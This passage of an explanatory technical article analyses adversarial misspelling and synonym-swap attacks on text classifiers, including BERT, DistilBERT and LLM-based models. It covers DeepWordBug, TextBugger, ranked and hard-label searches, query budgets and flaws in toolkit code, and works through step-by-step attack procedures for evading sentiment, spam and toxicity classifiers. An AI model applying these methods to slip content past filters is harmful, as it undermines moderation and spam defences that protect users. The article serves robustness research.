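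The number of words that are one substitution, insertion or deletion away from a given word falls strongly with its length, according to *CLEARPOND*, a database of similar words in five languages. The 27,751 English words in its list average 7.26 letters, so the seven-letter example of Gao and colleagues is typical of English vocabulary in length, but less typical of the words that an attack on film reviews would choose. The words that Li and colleagues' attack most often ranked as important include "bad", "awful", "stupid", "worst" and "terrible", three of which have five letters or fewer.

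An attack can still work when the misspelling happens to form another real word. If "dull" becomes "full", the model loses a negative word, though the reader may be confused because "The acting was full and lifeless" no longer looks like a simple typo. But if "bad" becomes "sad", the edit may fail because the new word is also negative.

Even a misspelling that isn't a word can be ambiguous. Jones and colleagues point out that "aut" could be "at" with an extra letter or "aunt" with one missing. A person would use the rest of the sentence to tell which word was meant.

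### How much the kind of edit matters

If almost every edit produces the same unknown token, the kind of edit should matter little. Gao and colleagues tested this on AG's News with a word-level LSTM. With edit distance limited to 30, the model's accuracy fell from 88.45% to between 12% and 15% for every kind of edit. Altering two letters in each chosen word instead of one made little difference, because further misspelling a word that is already unknown doesn't change the model's input. Accuracy went from 12.28% to 11.90% with substitutions and from 14.06% to 14.25% with deletions.

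An independent test gave the attacker more freedom. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked a word-level network that classified single-sentence film reviews with an accuracy of 79.2%. They tried every permitted edit until one changed the label. For attacks with two edits, they kept the single edit that had lowered the model's confidence most and then tried every possible second one. They altered only inner letters and left very common words and words of fewer than four letters alone. The accuracies under attack were:

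| Edit | AG's News, DeepWordBug | Film reviews, one edit | Film reviews, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 14.8% | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Deletion | 14.1% | 63.7% | 52.7% |
| Insertion | 12.3% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Substitution | 12.3% | 60.2% | 42.4% |

(The substitutions in the film reviews use neighbouring keys, while DeepWordBug picks any letter.)

Swaps came last in both studies. Gao and colleagues say this is because a swap counts as 2 towards their limit. That can't be the whole reason, because Pruthi and colleagues counted a swap as one edit, as Jones and colleagues do. Swaps also have a small disadvantage because swapping two identical letters, such as the two p's in "copper", changes nothing.

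On the film reviews, insertions and substitutions outperform swaps and deletions by a wider margin, about 4 points after one edit and about 10 after two. The difference has to come mainly from collisions, because an unknown token gives the model the same input whichever edit produced it. The inner letters of "boring" allow only three swaps and four deletions, but an attacker can try 130 insertions, with any of 26 letters in any of five places. Pruthi and colleagues likewise say that insertions and neighbouring-key edits are stronger because they offer more variations. Random edits may rarely produce a useful word, but an attacker who can test every edit will find the ones that do.

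Gao and colleagues also trained four word-level models on each of their eight collections, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 20,000 words. The attack worked about equally well against all of them. This is to be expected, because even 20,000 words are a tiny share of the possible strings, and the words that decide a label are mostly common enough to be in the smallest vocabulary.

A model with a much larger vocabulary could behave differently, because more misspellings may match entries in it. Spell checkers similarly miss a typing error that produces another word on their list, and *A note on undetected typing errors* recommends small, topic-specific lists for this reason. Vocabularies drawn from the web may also contain the misspellings themselves. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, describe a study of Reddit and Twitter posts by Nguyen and Grieve, who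 found that ordinary word vectors capture some spelling variants. The vectors capture deliberate variants such as "goooood" better than accidental ones, probably because people use the deliberate ones consistently. If a common misspelling has its own vector close to that of the correct word, the model keeps much of the evidence from that word. A test with a vocabulary of at most 20,000 words provides little evidence about such cases.

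### When the unknown token favours a class

So far the unknown token has counted as zero, but a model can learn to associate it with a class. Suppose it counts +1.0 towards "negative" in the simple classifier above. Misspelling "boring" then leaves a total of 0.1 instead of −0.9, so the probability of "negative" is 0.52 and the attack fails. If the token counts −1.0, the same misspelling lowers the probability to 0.13.

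In the Enron emails, the clearest real case, about 70% of unknown tokens appear in spam. If spam and legitimate mail contained equal numbers of words, an unknown token would be about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to appear in spam. A filter that treated every word as independent evidence would multiply the odds of spam by 2.3 for each unknown token, so ten misspellings would multiply them by about 4,800. An LSTM doesn't combine evidence this simply, but unknown tokens still push it toward spam. Gao and colleagues conclude that their attack is better at making legitimate mail look like spam than at making spam look legitimate.

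As in the earlier version of the paper, random edits were unusually damaging on Enron. They lowered the word-level model's accuracy by 29.7% there, but by at most 10.5% on the other seven collections. Editing the words chosen by gradients lowered it by only 20.5% on Enron. When a classifier treats any misspelling as evidence of spam, an attacker who wants legitimate mail blocked hardly needs to rank the words by importance.

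A spammer wants spam to pass as legitimate, but the model treats the unknown token as a sign of spam. Misspelling a word can still lower the spam score if the original word was stronger evidence of spam than the unknown token is. In one refinancing advertisement, misspelling "news" and "thousands" lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.14. The advertisement already contained "ref inance", a spammer's own attempt at disguise, and the model read the second half as an unknown token. Tricks like this help make the token a sign of spam. A word-level model with a fixed vocabulary can therefore learn that odd spellings in general are suspicious, though not that a particular one is.

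Gao and colleagues suggest that such biases may explain why the attack affects classes unequally. In one test, accuracy fell to 20% on the negative class but only to 60% on the positive class. The explanation is plausible, though they didn't check it by retraining a model with a neutral unknown token. It also can't apply everywhere, since they found very little bias in AG's News.

On Enron, 90% of the successful attacks left the model more than 0.9 confident in the wrong class. This also suggests that misspellings do more than remove evidence, since removal alone might leave the model unsure. Unknown tokens that count as evidence of spam could produce such confidence, although neural networks are often overconfident for other reasons.

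Other collections could have the same problem if one class contains more informal writing. Sperduti and Moreo cite a comparison by Baldwin and colleagues in which the share of out-of-vocabulary words rose as texts became less formal, from edited documents to tweets. In one version of their defence, Pruthi and colleagues replaced unrecognized words with a neutral word such as "a" instead of the unknown token, because the neutral word is spread similarly across the classes.

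### Choosing the most damaging bug

TextBugger doesn't leave the choice of edit to chance. For each word it attacks, it generates the possible bugs, puts each into the text in turn and asks the classifier for a new score. With x_k for the text containing bug *k*, it computes

score(k) = F_y(x) − F_y(x_k)

and keeps the bug with the highest score, which is the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most. The published procedure has no option to leave a word alone, so it inserts the best bug even if none of them lowers the confidence.

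"Boring" is too long for an inserted space, which leaves four candidates: "borng", "boirng", "b0ring" and "tedious". Suppose the original review scores 0.83 for "negative". In a strictly word-level model, each misspelling would become the unknown token and lower the score to 0.29, while "tedious" might leave it at 0.80. Choosing the candidate with the lowest score rules out the synonym but leaves the three misspellings tied. This selection step is more useful when the misspellings have different effects, for instance because the vocabulary contains common typos or because the model reads letters or fragments of words.

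Li and colleagues say TextBugger alters fewer words than DeepWordBug because of this selection; by their account, DeepWordBug picks a bug at random. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection, because they had DeepWordBug alter 10% of the words in every text, while TextBugger stops as soon as the label changes. TextBugger would probably have altered fewer words even with random bugs.

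TextBugger reports which bugs, or word changes, its attack chose most often. On film reviews, the attack most often inserted spaces against two commercial sentiment services and substituted similar characters against a third service and fastText, a text classifier from Facebook. It used deletions and near-synonyms less often. On toxic comments, similar characters were the most common choice against every system, and near-synonyms were the least common.

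Li and colleagues suggest that replacing a letter with a similar-looking character works well because people rarely make such errors by accident. Swaps and deletions are ordinary typos, so a large set of word vectors may include the misspellings they produce, but it is less likely to include "fo0lish". Substituting a near-synonym is harder because the new word must keep the meaning while changing the classifier's score.

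The success of inserted spaces is more puzzling, because the rules allow them only in words of five letters or fewer. Perhaps enough of the important words were short, such as "bad", "awful" and "worst". But given the examples with seven-letter words, the experiments may have inserted spaces into longer words too. If so, the shares describe a somewhat different attack from the one in the text. The shares also count how often TextBugger chose each bug, and a bug can be the best of the five while contributing little to changing the label.

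The near-synonym method changed "no" to "No" in one of the film reviews. Li and colleagues found that such capitalization was common in attacks on both their own models and the online services. They guessed that the word vectors distinguish upper and lower case. This must be true of GloVe, since TextBugger could only have found "No" among the neighbours of "no" if the two had separate entries. If a capitalized form has no entry, capitalizing the word makes it unknown even though it is spelled correctly.

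## The complete search and its cost in queries

An attack needs a ranking of words, a set of misspellings and a rule for when to stop. DeepWordBug and TextBugger have very different stopping rules, which affect how many words they alter and how many queries they send.

### The two procedures step by step

DeepWordBug, as Gao and colleagues published it, works like this:

1. Score every word of the text with one of the four importance scores.
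2. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Misspell the word at the top and add the edit distance of the change to a running total.
4. Continue down the list until the total reaches a fixed limit (30 in the main experiment).
5. Return the altered text.

The procedure doesn't check the label between edits. With a limit of thirty misspellings, it makes all thirty even if the second already changes the label, and if thirty aren't enough, it returns a text that doesn't change the label. The pseudocode also doesn't handle texts with fewer words than the edit limit, so on a very short review it would try to read past the end of its word list.

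TextBugger's black-box procedure has more steps:

1. Send each sentence to the classifier on its own, drop those that get a different label from the whole text, and sort the rest by confidence.
2. Score every word of the top sentence by deleting it, and sort the words.
3. Generate the permitted bugs for the top word, send one version of the text for each, and keep the bug that lowers the classifier's confidence most.
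4. Give up if the semantic similarity to the original has fallen to 0.8 or less.
5. Otherwise, return the text as a success if its label has changed.
6. If the label is still the same, go on to the next word and, once the sentence is finished, to the next sentence. Give up when no words are left.

The similarity check requires no queries, because the attacker runs the sentence encoder. It comes before the label check, so a text whose label has changed but whose similarity is 0.79 counts as a failure. The procedure doesn't go back to try a milder bug on the last word, even if one would have kept the similarity above the threshold.

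TextBugger also needs no extra queries to check the label, because step 3 has already sent the altered text. DeepWordBug would need one query for each check. With thirty possible edits, an attacker could test the text with fifteen of them, then with seven or twenty-two depending on the result, and so on. About five such tests find the smallest number of edits that changes the label, provided that the label stays changed when the attack alters more words.

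### Counting the queries for a short review

The classifier calls the earlier example, "The acting was dull and lifeless", negative with a probability of 0.95. Damaging only one of the adjectives doesn't change the label, but damaging both lowers that probability to 0.35. Suppose Replace-1 ranks "lifeless" first and "dull" second, as deletion did.

With a limit of two one-letter edits, DeepWordBug first sends 7 queries, one with the original text and six with versions that each have one word replaced by the unknown token. It then misspells both adjectives without further queries, and the attacker uses an eighth query to check whether the result fools the classifier.

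TextBugger needs 15 queries:

| What the attack sends | Queries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The original, which is also its only sentence | 1 | 0.95 for "negative" |
| Six versions with one word deleted | 6 | "lifeless" first, "dull" second |
| Four bugs for "lifeless" | 4 | 0.80 with the best one |
| Four bugs for "dull" | 4 | 0.35, so the label changes |

Under the length rules, "lifeless" is too long for an inserted space and "dull" is too short for a swap, so each word can take four of the five bugs.

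Both attacks alter the same two words here, so TextBugger's extra queries don't improve the result. An attacker who knew that the target was strictly word-level, and that most bugs would therefore score the same, could try one misspelling per word and finish in 9 queries.

### How the cost grows with the text

For a text of *n* words, DeepWordBug with Replace-1 needs *n* + 2 queries: the original, one version for each word, and the final check. The Combined Score needs every beginning and every ending of the text. There are *n* of each, but the full text counts as both, and the formula also requires the score of an empty text, so the ranking takes 2*n* queries and the whole attack 2*n* + 1. Gao and colleagues give the number of queries as "at most O(n)", meaning that it grows at most in proportion to the text's length. Against a character-level model, *n* is the number of characters, so ranking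 the same text takes several times as many queries.

TextBugger's cost depends on how soon it succeeds:

queries = 1 + s + w + b

Here *s* is the number of sentences, *w* is the number of words in the sentences the attack reaches, and *b* is the number of bugs it tries, about four for every word it alters.

Suppose that an IMDB film review of average length, 216 words, consists of twelve sentences of 18 words each, all negative when read alone:

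| Attack | Queries |
|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, Replace-1 | 218 |
| DeepWordBug, Combined Score | 433 |
| TextBugger, success after 4 words | 1 + 12 + 18 + 16 = 47 |
| TextBugger, success after a whole sentence | 1 + 12 + 18 + 72 = 103 |
| TextBugger, every word altered | 1 + 12 + 216 + 864 = 1,093 |

TextBugger needs far fewer queries if altering the first sentence is enough. If it has to alter two full sentences and start on a third, it needs more queries than DeepWordBug with Replace-1, although the similarity check would often end the attack before then. In Li and colleagues' black-box experiments on these reviews, TextBugger altered between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words on average, or roughly 3 to 19 words. On the assumptions above, that would take about 43 to 125 queries.

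These are estimates, because Li and colleagues report seconds rather than queries in their results tables. As a rough check, Abdukhamidov and colleagues counted 38 queries per text for TextBugger on SST-2, whose texts are single sentences. For a 20-word sentence in which the attack alters four words, the estimate is 1 + 20 + 16 = 37, because one query covers both the original text and its only sentence.

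For long texts, the number of queries TextBugger makes grows in proportion to the length, because it sends every sentence to the classifier once and a text twice as long has about twice as many sentences. In the example, it adds one query for every 18 words, while DeepWordBug adds one for every word. The TextBugger paper claims a computational complexity "sub-linear to the text length", which is wrong if complexity is measured in queries, since it would mean that doubling the length less than doubles the number of queries, however long the text gets.

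TextBugger uses a large fixed number of queries to score and alter one sentence, so over the range of ordinary reviews its total number of queries rises more slowly than the length. The recorded times fit this. IMDB reviews are 6.7 times as long as those in MR, a collection of short film reviews, yet TextBugger took only 1.4 to 6.4 times as long per text, depending on the system under attack. However, times are a rough substitute for query counts. DeepWordBug's times should have risen roughly in proportion to length, but they grew by a factor of 1.1 to 12.8.

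The sentence step has an even larger advantage when measured by the amount of text sent, which matters if a service charges by the character. Sending the twelve sentences separately takes 216 words in total, the same as one query with the full review. Ranking all 216 words by Replace-1 means sending nearly the full review 216 times, or more than 46,000 words.

### What ranking gains over random order

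Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, tested how much the search contributes to an attack's success. New attacks had often changed both the search and the permitted edits, so nobody could tell which change had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues held the permitted edits fixed and varied only the search. Their edits were synonym swaps, not misspellings, and all the attacks left stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "and") unchanged.

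They compared these searches, among others:

- **Ranked search** orders the words once, then gives each in turn its most damaging substitute until the label changes. For the ranking, they tried both the unknown token, as in Replace-1, and deletion, as in TextBugger.
- **Random order** does the same without a ranking.
- **PWWS** multiplies the unknown-token score of each word by the effect of its best substitute, so it has to try all the substitutes before it can rank anything.
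- **Full greedy search** tries every substitute for every word, makes the single best change, and starts again with the remaining words.
- **Beam search** works like full greedy search but keeps several partly altered texts at each round, eight in the version below.
- **Particle swarm optimisation** keeps sixty altered texts at once and repeatedly changes and recombines them.

For a text of *W* words with up to *T* substitutes each, ranked search needs on the order of *W* × *T* queries. Full greedy search needs on the order of *W*² × *T*, because it goes through the whole text again after every change.

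The results for BERT show how much depends on the texts and the substitutes. Yelp consists of fairly long customer reviews. HowNet and WordNet are databases of word meanings that supply the substitutes. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries:

| Search | Yelp, HowNet | Yelp, WordNet | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.3%, 279 | 53.9%, 118 | 48.8%, 49 |
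| Unknown-token ranking | 92.3%, 344 | 55.3%, 232 | 53.6%, 58 |
| Deletion ranking | 91.9%, 364 | 54.3%, 238 | 53.6%, 59 |
| PWWS | 95.1%, 1,300 | 58.2%, 395 | 73.6%, 205 |
| Full greedy search | 93.2%, 3,668 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 78.6%, 214 |
| Beam search | 95.6%, 19,810 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 81.2%, 632 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6%, 62,346 | 74.9%, 28,971 | 82.4%, 2,039 |

Of the fifteen combinations of model, texts and substitutes that Yoo and colleagues tested, the most favourable to ranking was on Yelp with HowNet. There, ranking added 20 points to the success rate of random order for 65 more queries, and full greedy search gained less than one further point with more than ten times as many queries. In eleven of the fifteen combinations, unknown-token ranking beat random order by less than 3.5 points. The four larger gaps all occurred with HowNet.

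Altering random words achieved almost nothing in the earlier experiments, where the attack could alter only a fixed number of words. Here a search in random order can continue through the whole text, so it usually reaches the important words eventually, but it alters more unimportant ones on the way. On Yelp it altered 11.2% of the words with WordNet and 7.5% with HowNet, compared with 9.0% and 4.7% for unknown-token ranking. Ranking therefore reduces the number of changes more dependably than it raises the success rate. It raises the success rate mainly when something limits the number of edits. Similarity thresholds impose such a limit indirectly, and random order may have done so badly with HowNet because it used up the permitted loss of similarity on words that hardly mattered.

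Ranking probably helps a misspelling attack on a word-level model more than these figures suggest, because the misspelling has the same effect as the unknown token used to score the word. A synonym keeps most of the word's meaning, so the score only roughly predicts how much damage it will do. The benchmark did not test misspellings.

The unknown-token and deletion rankings never differed by more than 1.6 points in success rate, so synonym-swap attacks work about equally well with DeepWordBug's Replace-1 ranking as with TextBugger's.

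The query counts are averages over successful attacks only, which makes searches that succeed only on easy texts look more efficient than they are. A failed attack can use many queries, because it may go through every word before it stops. Ranking the words also takes queries up front, so an attacker allowed fewer queries than there are words can't finish the ranking. Yoo and colleagues found that random order did better at the smallest query limits.

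They recommend beam search for short texts, and ranking for long ones or when the attacker has little time. On the short texts of MR, full greedy search raised the success rate from 53.6% to 78.6% and still needed only 214 queries. On "The acting was dull and lifeless", a full greedy search with TextBugger's bugs would send the original, 24 versions in the first round (four bugs for each of six words) and 20 in the second, which makes 45 queries instead of the 15 needed with ranking. That is practical for one sentence, but the same search would take too many queries on a review of 216 words.

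### Searches that save queries

An attack uses its queries to rank words and to test changes to the words it chooses, and later researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries each step needs.

BinarySelect, a method by Ghosh and Rusert, reduces the number of queries needed for the ranking. It removes each half of the text in turn and selects the half whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence more. It keeps splitting the selected half in the same way until a single word is left. For a text of 216 words, this takes about eight rounds of two queries, so the attacker finds one influential word with about 16 queries instead of 216.

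On the six-word review, the first round compares "The acting was" with "dull and lifeless". Removing the second group lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.35, so the search continues there and reaches "lifeless" after two more rounds. This takes six queries, as many as deleting each word once, and doesn't rank the other words. But the first round measures the full effect of the two adjectives, which the leave-one-out scores did not capture. The method fails when a half contains strong words for both classes, because their effects cancel out.

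Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, describe BinarySelect as a dramatic saving on long texts, but their own measurements don't bear this out. They compared it with word-by-word selection in 22 combinations of model and collection, again with synonym swaps. BinarySelect never needed fewer queries on average, and it tied only once. On IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, it used 484 queries and word-by-word selection used 425. The likely reason is that it picked less influential words. It altered 9% of the text instead of 7%, and every additional word meant trying another set of synonyms. (Belde and colleagues let the attacks alter as many words as they liked. BinarySelect could do better under a tight limit, where finding the first few words makes up most of the cost.)

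Hybrid Select splits the text into a few parts, chooses the most influential part, and splits again until the part contains less than 10% of the text. It then tests the remaining words one by one. A second version begins with the sentences, much as TextBugger does, but it removes each sentence and sends the rest, whereas TextBugger sends each sentence alone. This keeps the context that TextBugger loses, but it underrates a sentence if others express the same opinion.

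The paper reports a reduction of up to 25.82% in queries, and gives the example of a fall from 484 with BinarySelect to 362. Compared with the 425 queries of ordinary word-by-word selection, the saving is 15%, at nearly the same success rate (98% instead of 99%). Across the six models that Belde and colleagues attacked with IMDB reviews, the best sentence-level version ranged from 28% fewer queries, on GPT-2, to 1% more, on Llama 3. On Yelp reviews, it needed more queries than word-by-word selection for two of the five models.

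The second kind of cost, trying out changes, is the concern of Lv, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BufferSearch*. Their attack keeps a table of how far each synonym lowered the classifier's confidence in earlier texts. When the same word turns up in a new text, it sends only the synonyms with a good record. It sorts the candidates by their average effect, takes the one 30% of the way down the list as a benchmark, and keeps a candidate *c* only if a statistical test finds it more damaging than the benchmark *p*:

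t = (m_c − m_p) / √(v_c / n_c + v_p / n_p)

Here *m* is the average fall in confidence, *v* is the variance of those falls, and *n* is the number of times the attack has tried the synonym. A candidate passes if *t* is high enough, so the attack tries at most about 30% of the known synonyms.

Lv and colleagues found that BufferSearch used 32.6% fewer queries on average than TextFooler, a synonym attack that tries up to fifty candidates for each word. Against BERT on IMDB, queries fell from 694 to 502, while accuracy under attack stayed about the same (11.2% with TextFooler and 11.7% with BufferSearch). The reduction was 40% to 47% on the short MR reviews but 22% to 28% on the long IMDB reviews, probably because BufferSearch still ranks every word, and ranking takes up a larger share of the queries in a long text.

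For the same reason, this kind of memory would help misspelling attacks less. TextBugger tries about four bugs for each word, rather than fifty synonyms, so there is little to prune. DeepWordBug doesn't compare candidate bugs, and nearly all its queries go into ranking the words. Ranking with fewer queries would help both attacks more, though an attacker has to make sure the saved queries aren't used up altering less important words.

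An attacker can rank words without any queries by training a separate model on similar texts and using it to identify the important words. Lv and colleagues cite Explain2Attack, by Hossam and colleagues, as an example, and warn that its performance may depend on the choice of training texts. Using too few queries can also weaken an attack. An attack by Berger and colleagues that samples its changes at random used only 125 queries per review against BERT on IMDB, but the model still classified 62.8% of the reviews correctly.

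### When the target returns only a label

None of these rankings work unmodified in the hard-label setting. Deleting "dull" or "lifeless" from the review leaves the label negative, so the attacker can't tell that either word matters more than "acting". A common solution is to start with a text that already has the wrong label and bring it closer to the original.

Misspellings make this simple on a word-level model. The attacker misspells all six words, so the classifier receives only unknown tokens. Assuming that it scores 0.35 for "negative", as it does for an empty text, it labels the text positive. The attacker then restores the words one at a time. Restoring "The", "acting", "was" or "and" doesn't change the label, so those words stay correct. Restoring "dull" or "lifeless" brings the negative label back, so both must stay misspelled. The search takes 8 queries: one for the original,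 one for the fully misspelled text and six for the restorations. DeepWordBug with Replace-1 takes the same number.

The attack would not always work this well. If the review had been positive, misspelling every word would have left the label positive, and the attack could not have started. Models that read fragments of words may still recognise some of the misspelled text. The partly restored versions are nearly unreadable, so anyone monitoring the queries would notice them.

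Published hard-label attacks mostly swap words for synonyms, and they have much larger query budgets. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, compared seven of them with a limit of 1,000 queries per text. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words and had to keep a semantic similarity of at least 0.9. Some work backwards from a wrongly labelled text, as in the example. SSPAttack, for instance, swaps words until the label changes and then undoes the unnecessary swaps. Others use a substitute for the missing scores. VIWHard trains its own model to recognise important words, and LimeAttack estimates their importance with an explanation method.

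Against DistilBERT, the seven attacks had success rates from 12.5% to 73.9% on Yelp reviews and from 9.8% to 32.5% on AG's News. HQAAttack, which also starts from a wrongly labelled text and refines it, did best on both. Chen and colleagues then ran HQAAttack, VIWHard and TextHacker in succession, moving to the next attack whenever one failed. The three attacks shared 1,000 queries. This raised success to 75.1% on Yelp and 36.8% on AG's News. The gain was larger on some other targets, such as a convolutional network on SST-2, where the sequence reached 52.3% and no single attack exceeded 36.5%.

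These rates can't be compared directly with those of Yoo and colleagues, because the permitted changes differ, and Chen and colleagues report the query budget but not how much of it the attacks used. Still, ranked search with scores needed 364 queries or fewer on average in every combination that Yoo and colleagues tested, well under the 1,000 that hard-label attacks are allowed. Withholding probabilities makes it harder to attack a classifier with few queries, but evidently doesn't prevent attacks.

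### The same names in attack toolkits

Many later results for "DeepWordBug" or "TextBugger" come from toolkits, and the versions there don't always follow the papers.

TextAttack bars edits to stopwords. In the six-word review, this rules out changes to "The", "was" and "and", which an attacker has no reason to make. But stopword lists commonly include "no" and "not", which can decide a review's label. Li and colleagues left stopwords in because they had noticed that these words affect the predictions. One of their examples depends partly on changing "no" to "No", an edit that a toolkit with a typical stopword list couldn't make.

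The stopping rule can also differ. Yoo and colleagues, several of whom developed TextAttack, cite DeepWordBug as an example of ranked search, in which the attack tries all the options for a word, keeps the most damaging one and stops when the label changes. Gao and colleagues' pseudocode includes none of these steps after the ranking. With ranked search, DeepWordBug behaves much more like TextBugger without the sentence step. It alters fewer words than the original and uses more queries on each. If it tried one swap, one substitution, one deletion and one insertion per word, it would need 15 queries for the six-word review instead of 8.

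OpenAttack, another Python toolkit, stays closer to the original procedure but changes the edits. By default, its DeepWordBug ranks the words with Replace-1, takes the top five and replaces a random character in each with a look-alike from another alphabet or symbol set. It then checks the label once. It doesn't query the original text, because that score would be the same baseline for every word and wouldn't affect the ranking, so a text of *n* words takes *n* + 1 queries. In a long review, a limit of five words is much tighter than one of thirty edits, but in the six-word example it covers every word except the least important. A chosen word can also stay unchanged, because the list of look-alikes has no capital letters and the randomly picked character may be a capital.

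The optional settings in OpenAttack's published code contain what appear to be programming errors. The option for swapping letters calls the function for the head score, which expects different inputs, so it should stop with an error message. With the head, tail or combined score, the attack alters the least important words first, because the code sorts all scores in ascending order. That order is correct for Replace-1, where the code stores the probability that remains after a word is replaced, and a low value marks an important word. For the other three scores, the code stores the size of the change, so the most important words come last.

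In the six-word review, for example, the head scores are 0.45 for "dull", 0.15 for "lifeless" and zero for the rest. Sorting them in ascending order selects "The", "acting", "was", "and" and "lifeless" for alteration (leaving the full stop aside). "Dull" is left unchanged, so the classifier still scores the review about 0.80 for "negative" and the attack fails, although two edits should have been enough. The code also wrongly assigns each word the tail score of the word before it. Anyone who used this code to compare the four scores would conclude that Replace-1 is far better than the others, whether or not it is.

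## What changes when the model reads subwords, characters or bytes

A word-level model replaces "boirng" and every other string outside its vocabulary with the same unknown token. Most later classifiers build on BERT or similar pretrained models, which use a subword tokeniser. This splits text into frequent fragments, so a misspelled word becomes several pieces.

### From one unknown token to several fragments

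BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 entries, some of them whole words and some of them fragments. It looks for the longest entry that matches the beginning of a word, cuts that part off, and repeats the search on the rest. The sign "##" marks a piece that continues a word. Suppose that "boring" has an entry of its own, and that the longest entries matching two misspelled versions are these:

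```
boring   →   boring
boirng   →   bo  ##ir  ##ng
b0ring   →   b  ##0  ##ring
```

(I.e. the rule is WordPiece's, but the list of pieces is assumed. Another vocabulary might cut the words elsewhere.)

The model learns a vector for each piece from all the words in which that piece occurs. Thousands of sentences about dull things shape the vector for "boring", whereas "bo" and "##ng" occur in unrelated words and names, so their vectors contain hardly anything about dullness. A misspelling that replaces "boring" with such pieces still removes the model's most direct evidence.

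The model can recover some of a misspelled word's meaning in two ways. BERT's layers update each vector using the other vectors in the text, so the sequence "bo ##ir ##ng" can acquire a meaning that none of its pieces has, if the typo was common enough in the training text. The model can also use the rest of the sentence, because BERT was trained to predict hidden words from their surroundings. In "The music is lovely, but the plot is …", the word "but" makes criticism likely, whatever the last word is. "The plot is boirng" has no such clue, since a reviewer could just as well have called the plot clever.

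Ranking words by removing them becomes less reliable for an attacker, but trying several bugs for each word, as TextBugger does, becomes more useful. A subword model receives nearly all of Jones and colleagues' 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable" as different sequences, while a word-level model receives only 16 distinct sequences. This gives the subword model more information, but it also gives the attacker far more inputs to search for a failure.

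The common "uncased" version of BERT converts text to lower case first, so TextBugger's change from "no" to "No" has no effect on it. But its WordPiece tokenizer still has an unknown token, which replaces a whole word if any character in the word is missing from the vocabulary.

Splitting words into fragments also makes the input longer. *CAMOUFLAGE*, a study of attacks on misinformation detectors, ran DeepWordBug and TextBugger on a model that reads at most 128 tokens. If a text already fills that limit and the attack splits ten single-token words into three tokens each, the last twenty tokens are cut off. The model then loses any evidence in those tokens, even if the attack didn't edit them.

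### Characters and bytes

A character-level model has an entry for every letter, digit and punctuation mark, and a byte-level model has one for each of the 256 possible values of a byte. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte:

```
boring   98  111  114  105  110  103
boirng   98  111  105  114  110  103
```

The swap changes two of the six bytes, and a substitution changes one. Replacing the "o" with a Cyrillic look-alike puts two bytes in place of one, but no input can fall outside a byte-level model's vocabulary.

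The model is still vulnerable, because it has to recognize the altered sequence as "boring". In a convolutional network with filters seven characters wide, for example, one filter may have learned to respond to the letters of "boring". Every window that covers the whole misspelled word now contains a different pattern, so the filter's response may be too weak to affect the classification.

The model also has to learn which small spelling differences change a word's meaning and which are typos. If it learned only that similar spellings have similar meanings, it would confuse "dull" with "full". Training text is mostly spelled correctly, so it provides few examples of typos.

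A model that copes well with ordinary typos can still fail against an attacker who searches for typos that fool it. Suppose each misspelling has an independent 5% chance of changing the model's label. An attacker who tries forty would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. The real figure would be lower, because misspellings of the same word tend to succeed or fail together.

DeepWordBug lowered Char-CNN's accuracy less than the word-level model's, but still by a lot, which fits this account. Char-CNN was a small network without pretraining, so the result is weak evidence about how a modern byte-level model would perform.

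### DeepWordBug on BERT and on an LSTM

The best comparison between old and new models comes from TextAttack's own developers. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, ran the library's 2020 version of DeepWordBug on a word-level LSTM and on BERT-base. They used 1,000 texts from each collection, or 100 for IMDB. This version uses ranked search, so it stops when the label changes, and it allows an edit distance of up to 30. They ran TextFooler, the synonym attack, on the same models:

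| Texts | DeepWordBug, LSTM | DeepWordBug, BERT | TextFooler, LSTM | TextFooler, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.3% (16.8%) | 78.2% (21.2%) | 97.4% (13.6%) | 88.7% (18.7%) |
| SST-2 | 82.6% (17.1%) | 81.3% (18.9%) | 98.8% (14.2%) | 94.8% (16.9%) |
| IMDB | 97.6% (5.2%) | 80.9% (5.3%) | 100% (2.4%) | 100% (7.2%) |
| AG's News | 83.4% (19.4%) | 60.7% (25.1%) | 95.3% (17.2%) | 79.5% (23.5%) |

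The first figure in each cell is the success rate and the figure in brackets is the share of words changed. Morris and colleagues don't list accuracies with these results, but TextAttack skips texts that the model already gets wrong, so accuracy after the attack is the original accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. On AG's News, a starting accuracy of 90% would fall to about 15% for the LSTM and about 35% for BERT.

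BERT was harder to fool than the LSTM on every collection, though the 1.3-point gap on SST-2 is within sampling error. Even a larger gap on SST-2 might not mean much, because two LSTMs can evidently differ more than an LSTM and BERT do. In a separate test, Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on only 3,000 SST-2 texts, and DeepWordBug reduced its accuracy from 77.3% to 23.5%. That is a success rate of about 70%, some 13 points lower than for the LSTM in the table.

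A good part of BERT's advantage probably comes from pretraining, which makes the model better at using the rest of the sentence, rather than from subword fragments. TextFooler inserts correctly spelled words, so fragments should help little against it. Yet BERT gained 8.7 points against TextFooler on MR, compared with 8.1 against DeepWordBug, and it also gained more against TextFooler on SST-2. On AG's News it gained more against DeepWordBug's misspellings (22.7 points) than against TextFooler (15.8), so fragments may have helped there.

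BERT did worst on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to predict whether the first sentence implies the second. DeepWordBug succeeded on 99.0% of the pairs and changed only 9.8% of the words. No LSTM figure exists for comparison.

### TextBugger on newer and larger models

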